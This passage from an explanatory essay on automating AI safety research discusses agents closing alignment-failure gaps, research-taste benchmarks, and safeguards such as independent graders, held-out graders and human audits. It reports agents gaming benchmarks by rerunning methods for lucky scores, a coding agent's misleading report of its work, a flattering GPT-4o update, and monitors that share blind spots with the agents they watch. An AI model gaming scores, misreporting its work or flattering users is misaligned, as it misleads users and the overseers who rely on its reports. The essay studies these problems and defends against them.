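$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

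A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would close 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on another.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that its agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

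For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest between people and AI.

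The study also includes a check that misses some of the harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were small enough that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Every reported method passed the check, even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Claude models also did much of the checking. Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code and reviewed suspected cheating. Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the test conversations in Petri, a tool that probes models for misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often because agents reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But a monitor running on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots,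 so the true number could be higher.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's Petri alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, this result is weaker evidence of a lasting change than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

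### Choosing between research proposals

The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), covered a task with no objective measure. It tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preferences between two proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers per proposal. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal as that researcher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance.

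Newer models were not always better at the task. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 but scored lower. With 92 pairs, luck alone can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so even Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than chance.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison in *TASTE* favoured people, because the researchers discussed their judgements before settling on them and the models could not. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, little better than chance, and they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The study's author replied that reasoning models can use extra thinking time in place of a discussion, but accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

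The labels are also opinions about proposals that nobody had carried out. A model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

Some of the models' failures look fixable. Each proposal answered a question, and the researchers and models were both told not to judge proposals by how well they answered it. The models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

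### Is a checkable measure the dividing line?

Together, the two studies suggest that automation works when a task has a checkable measure and struggles otherwise. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes that AI take on tasks where success is a number anyone can verify, while people decide which numbers are worth raising. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to failures that existing benchmarks or audit tools can measure.

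A third result fits this view. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a different kind of research judgement: how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results. It measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human attempt on each of eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models can therefore show better research judgement than experts when experimental results show who was right.

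These tests also differ in whether the models got feedback. The models in TasteVal and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try something, see what happened and adjust, while the models in TASTE had to choose between two proposals without running either. Quick feedback may explain as much of the first two groups' success as an objective score does. If so, a failure that appears only after days of work would remain hard to fix even with a perfect benchmark. Chen and colleagues also expect this difficulty.

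A measure can also be easy to calculate but a poor guide to what people want. The drop in instruction-following passed a numerical check, and the coding agent's misleading report would pass a factuality check. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise, which counts against using one factuality score as the only training target. A better criterion is whether people have recently tested the measure on the kind of model now being trained. Factuality scores can meet that criterion for questions with a reference answer, but may not for an agent's long report on its own work.

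### Safeguards between the two positions

Using graders from different developers, as Google DeepMind does for FACTS, helps less when the graders make the same mistakes. If three graders each mislabel 10% of claims and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of claims. If all three mislabel the same 5% of claims and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8%, which is still better than a single grader. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pairing of judge and model against correct answers. A developer could use the same data to choose the graders whose mistakes overlap least, even if they aren't the most accurate.

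A held-out grader, which plays no part in training, can expose a model that has learned to exploit the training grader's quirks. OpenAI applies this idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra came from an attacking model that had produced no training data. But a held-out grader may make the same factual errors as the training grader, and it becomes less independent if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to select a method for further testing, so they relied on Petri for the final test in their main experiments.

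Random human audits can find mistakes that every grader shares, provided the audits include claims on which the graders agree. In 10,000 claims, the two graders that share half of their mistakes disagree on 1,000 and are both wrong on another 500. If people reviewed only the disagreements, they would miss all 500. A random sample of 400 claims on which the graders agree would contain about 22 shared mistakes, enough to reveal the problem.

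Auditors also need material they can follow. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper about its method before it saw any results, then locked the text. A person could compare that paper with the code and results without reading the full log, although in the study another Claude model compared it with the code.

An audit matters only if someone can act on it. In 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts, because the test results looked good. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, along with monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. But if these people wait for an alert, they can't stop a failure that the monitor misses, so they would also need time to read some of the work that raised no alert. OpenAI could also pause a release for a few days when a tester has doubts, and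 use that time to check a sample of answers.
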